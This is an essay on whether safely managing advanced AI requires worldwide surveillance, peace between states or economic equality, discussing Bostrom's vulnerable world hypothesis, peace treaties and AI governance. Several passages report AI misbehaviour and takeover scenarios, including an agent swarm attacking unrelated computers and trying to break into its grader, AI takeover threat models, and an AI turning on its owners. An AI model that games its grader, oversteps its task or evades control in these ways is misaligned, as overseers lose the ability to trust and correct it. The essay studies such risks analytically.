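# Does safely managing advanced AI require global surveillance and economic equality?

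## What is claimed to be necessary, and for what

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including superintelligence, which far exceeds them. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. Fist, Khan and colleagues observed in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) that AI now makes regular breakthroughs in mathematics and outperforms people at many parts of software development and cybersecurity.

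People who study the risks of AI disagree about what the world must put in place before the technology advances much further. The most demanding view is that the world must first be able to detect dangerous activity everywhere, be at peace, and be more economically equal. On this view, if any one of these conditions is missing, the outcome will not be safe. A writer can accept one condition and reject the others.

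The best-known argument for worldwide surveillance is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom argues that if an invention ever made mass destruction easy for individuals, a general defence would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention exists. His main examples are nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. Applying the argument to AI requires the further premise that AI will put comparable weapons within easy reach.

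The argument for requiring peace is that governments that expect to fight each other will want AI for fighting and may not wait for careful testing. The first state to get advanced AI might also secure permanent military or economic supremacy. The peace needed to prevent this race would be a settlement in which neither side fears what the other would do with a lead. The absence of war between great powers would not be enough, since the United States and China are not at war and are racing anyway.

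The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) puts "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism" first among four clusters of extreme risk from AI. If AI does more of the work, a smaller share of income goes to workers and a few winners take most of the market. Workers lose their bargaining position, and the relative equality on which democracy rests may disappear with it. Dafoe describes a danger that AI brings, but anyone who says that equality must come first is also claiming that an unequal world will be unable or unwilling to repair the damage afterwards.

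### Four dangers

"Managing advanced AI safely" covers at least four different problems.

The first danger is misuse by individuals or small groups, such as a terrorist who gets an AI system to help design a pathogen. Another is a race or a war between states. Each side fears that its rival will gain a decisive lead, so it skips safety work or attacks before the rival grows too strong. Bostrom notes that a military technology can raise this danger just by favouring whoever strikes first.

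Loss of control is different again, because the AI pursues ends that nobody gave it and people cannot stop it. In a small version that has already happened, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of its members for the group's success, and tried to break into the program that was grading it. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the rival company Anthropic, gives this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for slowing down. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

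Finally, whoever controls advanced AI could use it to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, calls this "human takeover" and lists it separately from AI takeover. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for loss of control is to make AI do what its operators intend, and a perfectly obedient system would help an operator who wanted to seize power.

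The three proposed preconditions line up with these dangers only in places:

| Danger | Global surveillance | Peace between states | Greater economic equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by individuals or small groups | Bears on it directly: could catch an attack in preparation | Does little: a lone attacker needs no war | May remove some grievances, but not every motive |
| Race or war between states | Does little unless it reaches inside governments' own projects | Bears on it directly | Indirect: may ease some rivalries |
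| Loss of control over the AI | Could find hidden projects; does not make any system safe | Indirect: takes away a reason to hurry | Does almost nothing |
| Seizure of power by whoever controls the AI | May make it worse | Does little: a coup can happen in peacetime | Helps if it spreads power as well as income |

The value of surveillance varies more than that of any other measure, depending on the risk. It helps most against misuse, but a government that can watch everyone in real time already has one of the main instruments of a dictatorship. So a person who fears terrorists and a person who fears tyrants can agree on the facts about surveillance and still disagree about whether to have it.

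Peace helps prevent loss of control indirectly. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on making AI systems do what people intend. Peace might provide that time, but someone would still have to do the research. Two friendly countries could also jointly build a system that neither can control.

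### Necessary, sufficient, or just helpful

Global surveillance or economic equality could be necessary for safely managing advanced AI without being sufficient, or could merely help. Claims of necessity can also differ on timing. A condition might have to be in place before development starts, by some later stage of development, or only once the AI has been built. People may also sincerely believe a condition is necessary until someone achieves the same goal without it.

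To say that global surveillance is necessary is to say that no acceptable route to safety avoids it, so one workable substitute would refute the claim. It is much easier to defend the claim that surveillance would help, but then its drawbacks count against it, as they would for any other policy. Because these are claims about risk, "necessary" is best understood to mean that without the condition disaster is too likely to accept, not that it is certain.

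Bostrom claims that worldwide surveillance is necessary for a *general* ability to cope with any invention that lets individuals cause mass destruction. He thinks narrower measures give partial protection against particular threats. For biology, he suggests background checks on staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur experimenters, and a few closely monitored firms that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Much of the dispute is over whether AI requires the general ability or only some well-chosen narrow measures.

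ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, disputes the common assumption that the United States cannot slow its AI development unless China agrees to do the same. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely, such as training on the output of American models or copying methods that American companies have already proved. If American development slowed, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. The analysis concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily needing a deal, though a deal might still help.

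The claim also depends on when a condition must hold, whether before anyone builds advanced AI, before anyone deploys it widely, or only afterwards. The Forethought researchers think the order matters a great deal, because they expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Institutions that need years to change would not keep up. The researchers think some tasks can wait until capable AI can help, but that agreements to share power afterwards are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. This is probably because parties will accept such an agreement while nobody knows who will come out ahead, but the winner will have much less reason to accept it later.

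This leaves room for middle positions. Someone might think it hopeless to wait for an equal world before building advanced AI, but still insist that rules for sharing the gains be in force before companies use it across the economy.

### Equality of what?

"Economic equality" runs together several things that need not move in step.

Dafoe's worry about workers' shrinking share concerns income inequality within countries, but there is also inequality between countries. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Many governments that want a say over AI therefore cannot build a rival to the leading systems. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues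 expect the harmful effects to fall disproportionately on poorer countries with weak state institutions, economies that depend on labour-intensive exports, or recurring armed conflict.

Inequality of power matters most for the danger of takeover, and it can grow while incomes converge. The Forethought researchers think AI could bring enough abundance to give everybody a life that today's billionaires would envy. But if one ruler controlled the AI and shared the proceeds equally, incomes would be equal and nobody else would have a say in anything. The researchers' proposals against concentration of power address who controls AI and its hardware. They suggest spreading data centres and the key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

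Not every kind of equality reduces rivalry. If China caught up with the United States in computing capacity, the two countries would be more equal, but each might have more reason to fear losing a close race.

### Watching people and checking rules

Global surveillance here means continuous worldwide monitoring of people's activities that can trigger intervention. Nothing on that scale exists, but parts of it do. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) describes mobile cameras that catch citizens littering, with AI to analyse the footage, and a facial recognition system that lets Malaysian police identify passers-by from body cameras in real time. Systems like these can collect data before anyone has found a use for it. In a 2019 index, 56 of 176 countries used AI in some capacity to keep their cities "safe".

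Verification means checking whether a party keeps to a stated rule, ideally without learning anything else about it. Arms control is the usual model. The SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union capped numbers of missiles, which satellites can count. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, gives both examples and argues that a limit on how fast AI improves itself has nothing obvious for a satellite to count, because a data centre training the next generation of AI looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

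How much surveillance verification requires depends on what is being restricted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Large-scale training needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Research happens in conversations, in notebooks and on ordinary computers, so checking it comes much closer to watching people.

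### Who checks?

These distinctions matter in practice in late 2026, because the heads of leading AI companies now say openly that development should slow down and governments have begun to respond. Every plan for a slowdown raises the question of who would verify it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company that slowed alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. In July, 1,386 AI company employees signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that countries face the same pressure and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately.

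For now, AI companies mostly check themselves or hire the people who check them. On 29 September six technology executives signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of it as "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Amodei has gone further and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Banking offers a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside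 the firms they oversee.

There is less oversight between countries. At their September summit, the American and Chinese presidents set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither measure lets one country inspect the other's laboratories, a gap that opponents of a slowdown emphasize. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* says that no inspector could confirm what companies do in a country as large and closed as China, so a pact would slow only the United States.

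This is partly true today. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that the tools for checking what a data centre is computing are not ready to deploy. But it does not conclude that a treaty is impossible. Governments that wanted to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. With better tools, the data centres could be switched back on.

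## The case for worldwide surveillance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial technologies, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and adds that nobody can put a ball back.

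### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

In real life, Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. In the imagined history, he would have persuaded few people without giving a reason, and giving it would have spread the idea. If the American government had closed the physics departments, their students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway.

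Confiscating the ingredients would have worked little better. A government could ban glass production and collect batteries, but broken glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Even the optimistic version of the story ends with many cities in ruins, on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials, paid informants and constant digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

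Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is believed to have had one. Treaties deserve some of the credit, but the difficulty of making bomb material also helped a great deal.

### The hypothesis

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises from this story. It states that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

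Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and identifies three features of it. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

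"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and more than twice the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger outweighs reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

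The hypothesis alone does not show that surveillance is necessary. In principle, changing any of the three features might be enough, and so might ending technological development. Bostrom argues for surveillance by ruling out the alternatives, so his case depends on how strong his arguments against them are.

### Four ways to be vulnerable, and where AI fits

In a *Type-1* vulnerability ("easy nukes"), some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects that somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few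 years.

In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, or "safe first strike", ordinary incentives push powerful actors towards enormous destruction. The Cold War became more stable in the mid-1960s, when both superpowers could be reasonably sure of being able to retaliate, largely because they had missiles on submarines. A technology that made submarines easy to track would have removed that assurance, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted.

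*Type-2b*, "worse global warming", involves a great many people who each do a little harm because it benefits them. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. *Type-0* is an honest accident. His example is a physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider this vanishingly unlikely, but scientists do miscalculate. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion.

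Advanced AI could plausibly create all four types. Bostrom names it only as a possible source of Type-2a, so the other rows below extend his scheme.

| Type | How advanced AI could create it | Main remedy on Bostrom's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | A small group uses AI to design and make a pathogen | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Rivals launch unsafe AI, or attack early, for fear of losing a race | Global governance |
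| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Many firms each hand a little more control to AI because their competitors do | Global governance, plus ordinary enforcement at home |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | Developers cooperate and test carefully, but still misjudge a system | More caution, provided that nobody else rushes ahead |

The closest parallel to the AI race is a variation on the first atomic bomb test. Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project scientist, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations ruled this out. Bostrom supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. The leader in a race to superintelligence could face a similar choice between launching an unsafe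 system and giving up the lead to someone more reckless.

AI could create a Type-1 vulnerability through the other weapons it makes possible. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that superintelligence could rapidly uncover dangerous technologies that people might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found, and that it would greatly reduce the expertise and money needed to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that nuclear-style deterrence does not apply once terrorists have such AI, so each offensive technology requires a defense.

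Surveillance of individuals mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom finds it unclear how domestic surveillance could help with Type-2a, and thinks it might well make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that could tax, conscript and propagandise effectively. He instead proposes an authority that can forbid states to use the technology destructively and inspect them as intrusively as necessary.

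### Why milder measures fall short

Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention worldwide is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it succeeded. He does favour giving up particularly dangerous research. For example, he would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. He would also speed up protective inventions so that they arrive before the threats they guard against. These steps gain time, but they do not solve the problem if defence stays harder than attack.

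Secrecy fails for the same reasons that the imaginary Szilard failed. Restricting materials works well against ordinary nuclear weapons but badly against anything that people can make from household goods. Deterrence cannot stop people who are willing to accept any consequence, even if the police catch every one of them afterwards.

The specialised chips needed for large-scale training are more like enriched uranium than glass, because they are hard to obtain. But if a dangerous model could run on an ordinary computer, the ingredients would already be everywhere, like glass. Bostrom's elimination argument applies to AI only to the extent that the second description is right.

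### One person in a million

Another option is to change people's motives so that nobody wants to destroy anything. Bostrom finds it plausible that the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who do want to cause such destruction, includes more than one person in a million. In a world of a little over 8 billion people, that is more than about 8,000 people.

He bases the figure on the diversity of human beings, not on a count or survey. Whatever the act, he argues, some small fraction of people would do it, out of ideological hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what happens.

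Whether 8,000 people could kill 1.2 billion depends on the weapon. Each would have to kill about 150,000, close to the usual estimate of deaths at Hiroshima. Nearly all of them would have to try and succeed, which is hard to believe. If the bombs were ten times as deadly, 800 successful attacks would be enough. One release of a pathogen that can kill billions would also be enough.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of potential attackers would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. He treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. If there are 8,000 potential attackers, civilisation is in danger from any weapon that requires up to 8,000 of them, a range of nearly four factors of ten. Halving their number removes the danger only from weapons that require between 4,000 and 8,000, which is about 8 per cent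 of that range on a scale of factors of ten.

He finds changing the motives of states more promising, because there are so few states. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if countries felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

After ruling out the other options, Bostrom is left with two measures. *Preventive policing* means stopping a highly illegal act before it happens, with extremely high reliability, even when the person cannot be deterred. *Global governance* means being able to make states cooperate when they have strong reasons not to. The world would need both to guard against a pathogen that could kill billions, since one country that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Under his hypothesis, a single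 dominant superpower could impose the scheme on everyone else.

Even if policing stopped 99.9 per cent of these 8,000 people, about eight would get through. Eight ruined cities would be horrifying but well short of Bostrom's threshold, whereas eight releases of the pathogen would reach it. For a nine in ten chance of stopping everyone, the police could miss no more than about one attacker in 76,000.

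### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and activities. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

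The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. Encryption would not protect a suspect's computer, because the tag captures the screen and the keyboard. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of how people could use such a system.

Bostrom supposes that monitoring one person might come to cost around 140 dollars a year, and says that monitoring everybody would then cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been about 1.08 trillion dollars. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly 88 trillion dollars), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly 135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom does not say which measure he used, but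 his statement was true in 2019 only at purchasing power parity. Market rates are arguably the fairer comparison for cameras and computing, which sell on world markets.

Growth and inflation have since closed the gap. With about 8.3 billion people, the total cost would now be 1.16 trillion dollars a year, just under 1 per cent of a world output near 120 trillion at market exchange rates. But in countries where yearly output per head is below 1,000 dollars, the tag would cost more than 14 per cent of that, so richer countries would probably have to pay.

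The 140 dollars is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of today's cost. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would save money on police, courts and prisons. These savings depend on the system working as intended.

Bostrom suggests that governments without a Panopticon might resort to something cruder, such as locking up anybody who, on unreliable evidence, seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. If each person imprisoned had exactly a 1 per cent chance, a government would lock up about a hundred people for each real plotter, or 800,000 people to hold 8,000 plotters. He expects the public would strongly support this policy after losing a few great cities.

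### Why it would have to come first

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a worldwide surveillance system after a black ball appears. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible. Disarmament would have reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort achieved only limited cuts. Governments need time to explain why they want an agreement, negotiate it and set up the institutions, and one country may change its mind before another is persuaded.

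Worldwide surveillance would also take many years to build, but there could be very little warning that it was needed. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and, a week later, a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The world might then have only days or hours to respond.

He suggests building the capability in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", but hopes that limiting what each official can see, which he calls structured transparency, would reduce the danger.

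The timing argument is less straightforward for AI than for the blogger's weapon. AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, so the world might get some warning. But a few months would be little help in building the Panopticon, which takes many years. The Panopticon also needs AI good enough to interpret what 8 billion people are doing, so a government that wanted it in place before advanced AI would have to run it with weaker AI.

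### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not. He does not claim that global surveillance is desirable overall. He says almost nothing about its downsides because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor.

He claims that the hypothesis gives people one reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. The reason supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns. In practice, he would start with narrower measures in particular fields, like those he proposes for biology.

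### Is the world friendly?

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. Someone who believes this can support open scientific research and deal with harmful inventions one at a time, much as governments did with asbestos and leaded petrol.

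Nielsen offers this as a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis and sees a range of positions in between. The two hypotheses could both be true, because Nielsen writes of civilisation being extinguished and Bostrom of losing 15 per cent of humanity. If the worst possible technology would almost certainly kill a fifth of the world's people but could never kill the rest, the world would be both friendly in Nielsen's sense and vulnerable in Bostrom's.

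Nielsen implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life, but now takes the alternative seriously. He thinks many technology enthusiasts treat friendliness as obvious without arguing for it. He doubts it partly because experts have badly misjudged new physics. Admiral William Leahy, the American chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but he was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. The price of energy does not keep nuclear weapons rare either. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about 50,000 dollars.

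Some people argue that if destroying the world were easy, it would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen answers that random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations in billions of years, whereas a person who understands the chemistry can deliberately look for a destructive one. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the past, but it is not evidence that a black ball exists.

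Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argues that it is better to ask *how* vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, although it took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. If vulnerability comes in degrees, policing can too, which makes Bostrom's advice to begin with particular fields easier to accept than his Panopticon.

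### Doubts about the premises

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brewer (2022) examines both the premises and the remedy, and concludes that worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. Brewer mainly doubts that enough people both want a global catastrophe and could cause one. Terrorists with other goals can sometimes negotiate, while those who want destruction for its own sake cannot, but are fewer and probably less competent. Causing mass death already seems feasible and some people want to do it, yet it keeps not happening. Either it is harder than it looks, the people who want it are incompetent, or existing precautions work better than they seem to.

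Bostrom can accept much of this. His figure of one in a million already assumes that nearly everybody is harmless, and a technology counts as a black ball because it removes the need for competence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Nielsen reports that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult killed dozens. So the intention to cause mass death is real, but in the 1990s even a rich and organised group mostly failed. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would supply the missing skill.

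Brewer also questions the assumption that technological development will continue. Bostrom's case is weaker here, at least for AI. He shows that stopping *all* invention is hopeless, but pausing one expensive technology developed by a few companies is a much smaller request.

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, objects that technologies are not independent draws from the urn, because one invention can counter another. Cheap, effective vaccines, for example, would protect people against bioterrorism. If an urn holds only a black ball and its antidote, drawing one ball at a time brings an even chance of facing the danger unprotected, which drawing both together avoids. So if every danger has an antidote, faster and broader progress could make the world safer.

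Bostrom agrees that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, but he thinks that for some dangers, perhaps including nuclear weapons, no such protection may be possible. Where protection is possible, it also has to be put into use. Nielsen points out that society-wide defences often advance at the speed of institutions rather than technology, and he gives fire as an example. Instead of making matches safe, Americans rely on building codes, fire-resistant materials and detection, which cost the United States more than 300 billion dollars in 2014. That was about 1.7 per cent of the country's output, spent on a single danger, and the Panopticon would take a smaller share of the world's output.

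## The case that peace and trust must come first

If two governments race to build superintelligence because neither wants the other to have it first, watching individuals would do little to stop them. Some writers conclude that relations between rivals must change before anyone builds such a system, but they disagree about how much. One proposal is a treaty against war, another is more trust between people, and the most ambitious is a gradual move towards world government.

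### A treaty to end war

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, argue that a superintelligence would be a catastrophic risk if it emerged while states still treat war as normal. A state might use it to fight for global domination, or the AI might do so on its own behalf. A nuclear power that expected a rival to succeed might strike first.

Carayannis and Draper think a war between countries could lead to a war with an AI. Engineers might give an AI values that most of humanity shares, such as compassion, and politicians preparing for a conflict might then order changes to suit one country. They expect hasty changes to leave the AI with inconsistent goals and a reason to distrust the people altering it. A system adapted to win a war might later turn on the state that owned it. The usual worry about AI races is that they leave too little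 time for safety work. If this conjecture is right, rivalry could also undo safety work that engineers had already finished.

Their remedy is the Universal Global Peace Treaty, drafted by a working group of academics and peace campaigners. Members would promise not to declare or wage war on each other, above all nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including war that uses AI. They would teach peace in schools and try to gradually reduce deaths from armed conflict. A country could report a breach to the United Nations. Under an optional protocol, members would also negotiate an end to their civil wars through a peace commission. A separate convention would ban members from ever developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring cyberweapons or superintelligence weapons.

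The treaty would take effect once 40 countries had ratified it. About 36 members of the United Nations have no armed forces, so those countries and four others could bring it into effect without ratification by any state building advanced AI. Enforcement would rest on Article 2 of the UN Charter, which already requires members to refrain from threatening or using force. Members have fought many wars since accepting it, and China, Russia and the United States can each veto Security Council action against themselves.

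Carayannis and Draper therefore rely mostly on reputation. They draw on political scientist Giovanni Mantilla's study of British and American archives about the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which found that both governments joined partly out of self-interest and partly to avoid looking uncivilised. American officials also wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union did, to deny it a propaganda victory.

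This kind of pressure works best when states lose little by obeying, and Carayannis and Draper themselves say the terms must not be too onerous. Giving up a weapon that might win every future war is very onerous. Their convention on AI follows the pattern of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union joined in the 1970s and then secretly violated on a huge scale.

They also hope the treaty will influence the AI itself. A superintelligence might read it as evidence that humanity wants peace, and hesitate to break a rule that most countries had accepted. They suggest inviting a young superintelligence to sign, and conclude that the treaty is "likely the only social measure" that could dissuade a superintelligence from a war for domination. This is the closest they come to saying that peace is necessary, and it is the weakest part of the argument. An AI that already cared what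 people wanted would have little inclination to conquer them, while one that did not care would learn from the treaty only how countries were likely to respond.

Carayannis and Draper credit the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa with the idea that the lack of world peace is itself a risk factor. His *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019), which the collection *Artificial Superintelligence* reprints, nearly reverses their order of events. Yamakawa thinks people have never managed to keep the peace on their own, but that advanced AI could do it for them if three conditions are met. The AI system must run continuously and stably, it must have a way to intervene in human conflicts on the basis of a common value, and all human societies must share at least one value.

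Yamakawa examines only the condition about stability. He imagines self-reproducing machines that humans have sent to make another planet habitable. As the machines spread out and learn separately, they develop different local goals, group with machines like themselves, and start to compete for resources. His solution is for other machines to settle disputes by determining which goal better serves the original mission. Carayannis and Draper supply the other two conditions. Their common value is world peace, established by treaty, and their method of intervention is Article 2. But if Yamakawa is right that people cannot end war alone, a world that waits for peace before building advanced AI may never build it.

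### Harari's paradox of trust

The historian Yuval Noah Harari asks leaders of AI development why they are moving so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them say they would rather be careful, but that a more ruthless competitor would win if they slowed down. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligence they are building, the same people say yes. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, Harari (2025) calls this a paradox because they trust an unknown kind of mind more than they trust other people.

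Harari thinks the evidence favours trusting other humans over trusting AI. People have thousands of years of experience with each other, including with the craving for power and the forces that restrain it. They once trusted only a band of a few dozen, and now eat food grown by strangers on other continents. Nobody has comparable experience with AI, and even primitive systems can lie and adopt goals that their developers did not foresee. He concludes that people should build more trust in each other before they build superintelligence.

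At an event in Tokyo eight days earlier, Harari called distrust between humans, rather than AI, the biggest crisis in the world. Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) also records his feeling that the chance of a global agreement on AI risks had "evaporated" since the American election, though he thought there was still time to build enough trust. The dialogue that the American and Chinese presidents set up in September 2026 is far from such an agreement, but it suggests that he was somewhat too pessimistic about the prospects for talks.

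The developers' two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because a developer can distrust a rival's aims and still trust an AI whose aims the developer chose and tested. Harari's comparison shows that developers have little experience to support this confidence, but it does not show that trust between people would make the AI controllable. He says that "together, humans can control AI", but gives no argument for this.

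The company heads who now call for a slowdown have evidently lost some confidence in what they are building, yet they are still racing. This supports Harari's diagnosis, because it suggests that fear of competitors alone can keep the race going.

His food example also suggests that trust may not have to come first. Shoppers do not know the farmers, so they rely on inspectors, courts, and shops with a reputation to lose. Much of the trust between strangers developed after someone started checking.

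### Bess's path to shared government

Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, makes the plainest claim that global competition must change. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), he writes that keeping AI aligned with human interests will be "well-nigh impossible unless we make fundamental changes in the competitive global environment". He means political, economic and military competition. He argues that climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics pose the same problem, because every sensible restriction fails when each country expects another to ignore it.

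Bess cites Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan of the 1980s, which he thinks went nowhere because Reagan did not also try to change the rivalry between the superpowers. But American engineers did not know how to build an impenetrable shield, so the plan would probably have failed even if the superpowers had been on friendly terms.

He does not think a dangerous take-off in AI is inevitable, and compares it with supersonic flight. In the 1950s some writers expected hypersonic airliners by 2000. Engineers built Concorde, but it cost too much to run, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. This shows that societies do not build everything they can. The comparison is less encouraging about AI, because airlines gave up speed to save money, whereas companies expect to make a great deal of money from advanced AI and armies expect to win with it.

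Bess proposes to change the competitive environment in stages. The chapter *Constructive Moves on the International Front for the Next 25 Years* (2022) starts with treaties, including one on AI and cyberwarfare and one on biological weapons that provides for inspections. Countries would also enlarge the UN Security Council and restrict the veto. In *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch*, he puts an elected world parliament and a standing UN army in the second half of the century. By about 2150, national governments would still do most of the governing within a federal system, while the UN coordinated military security, climate and dangerous technologies. He says these dates are speculative.

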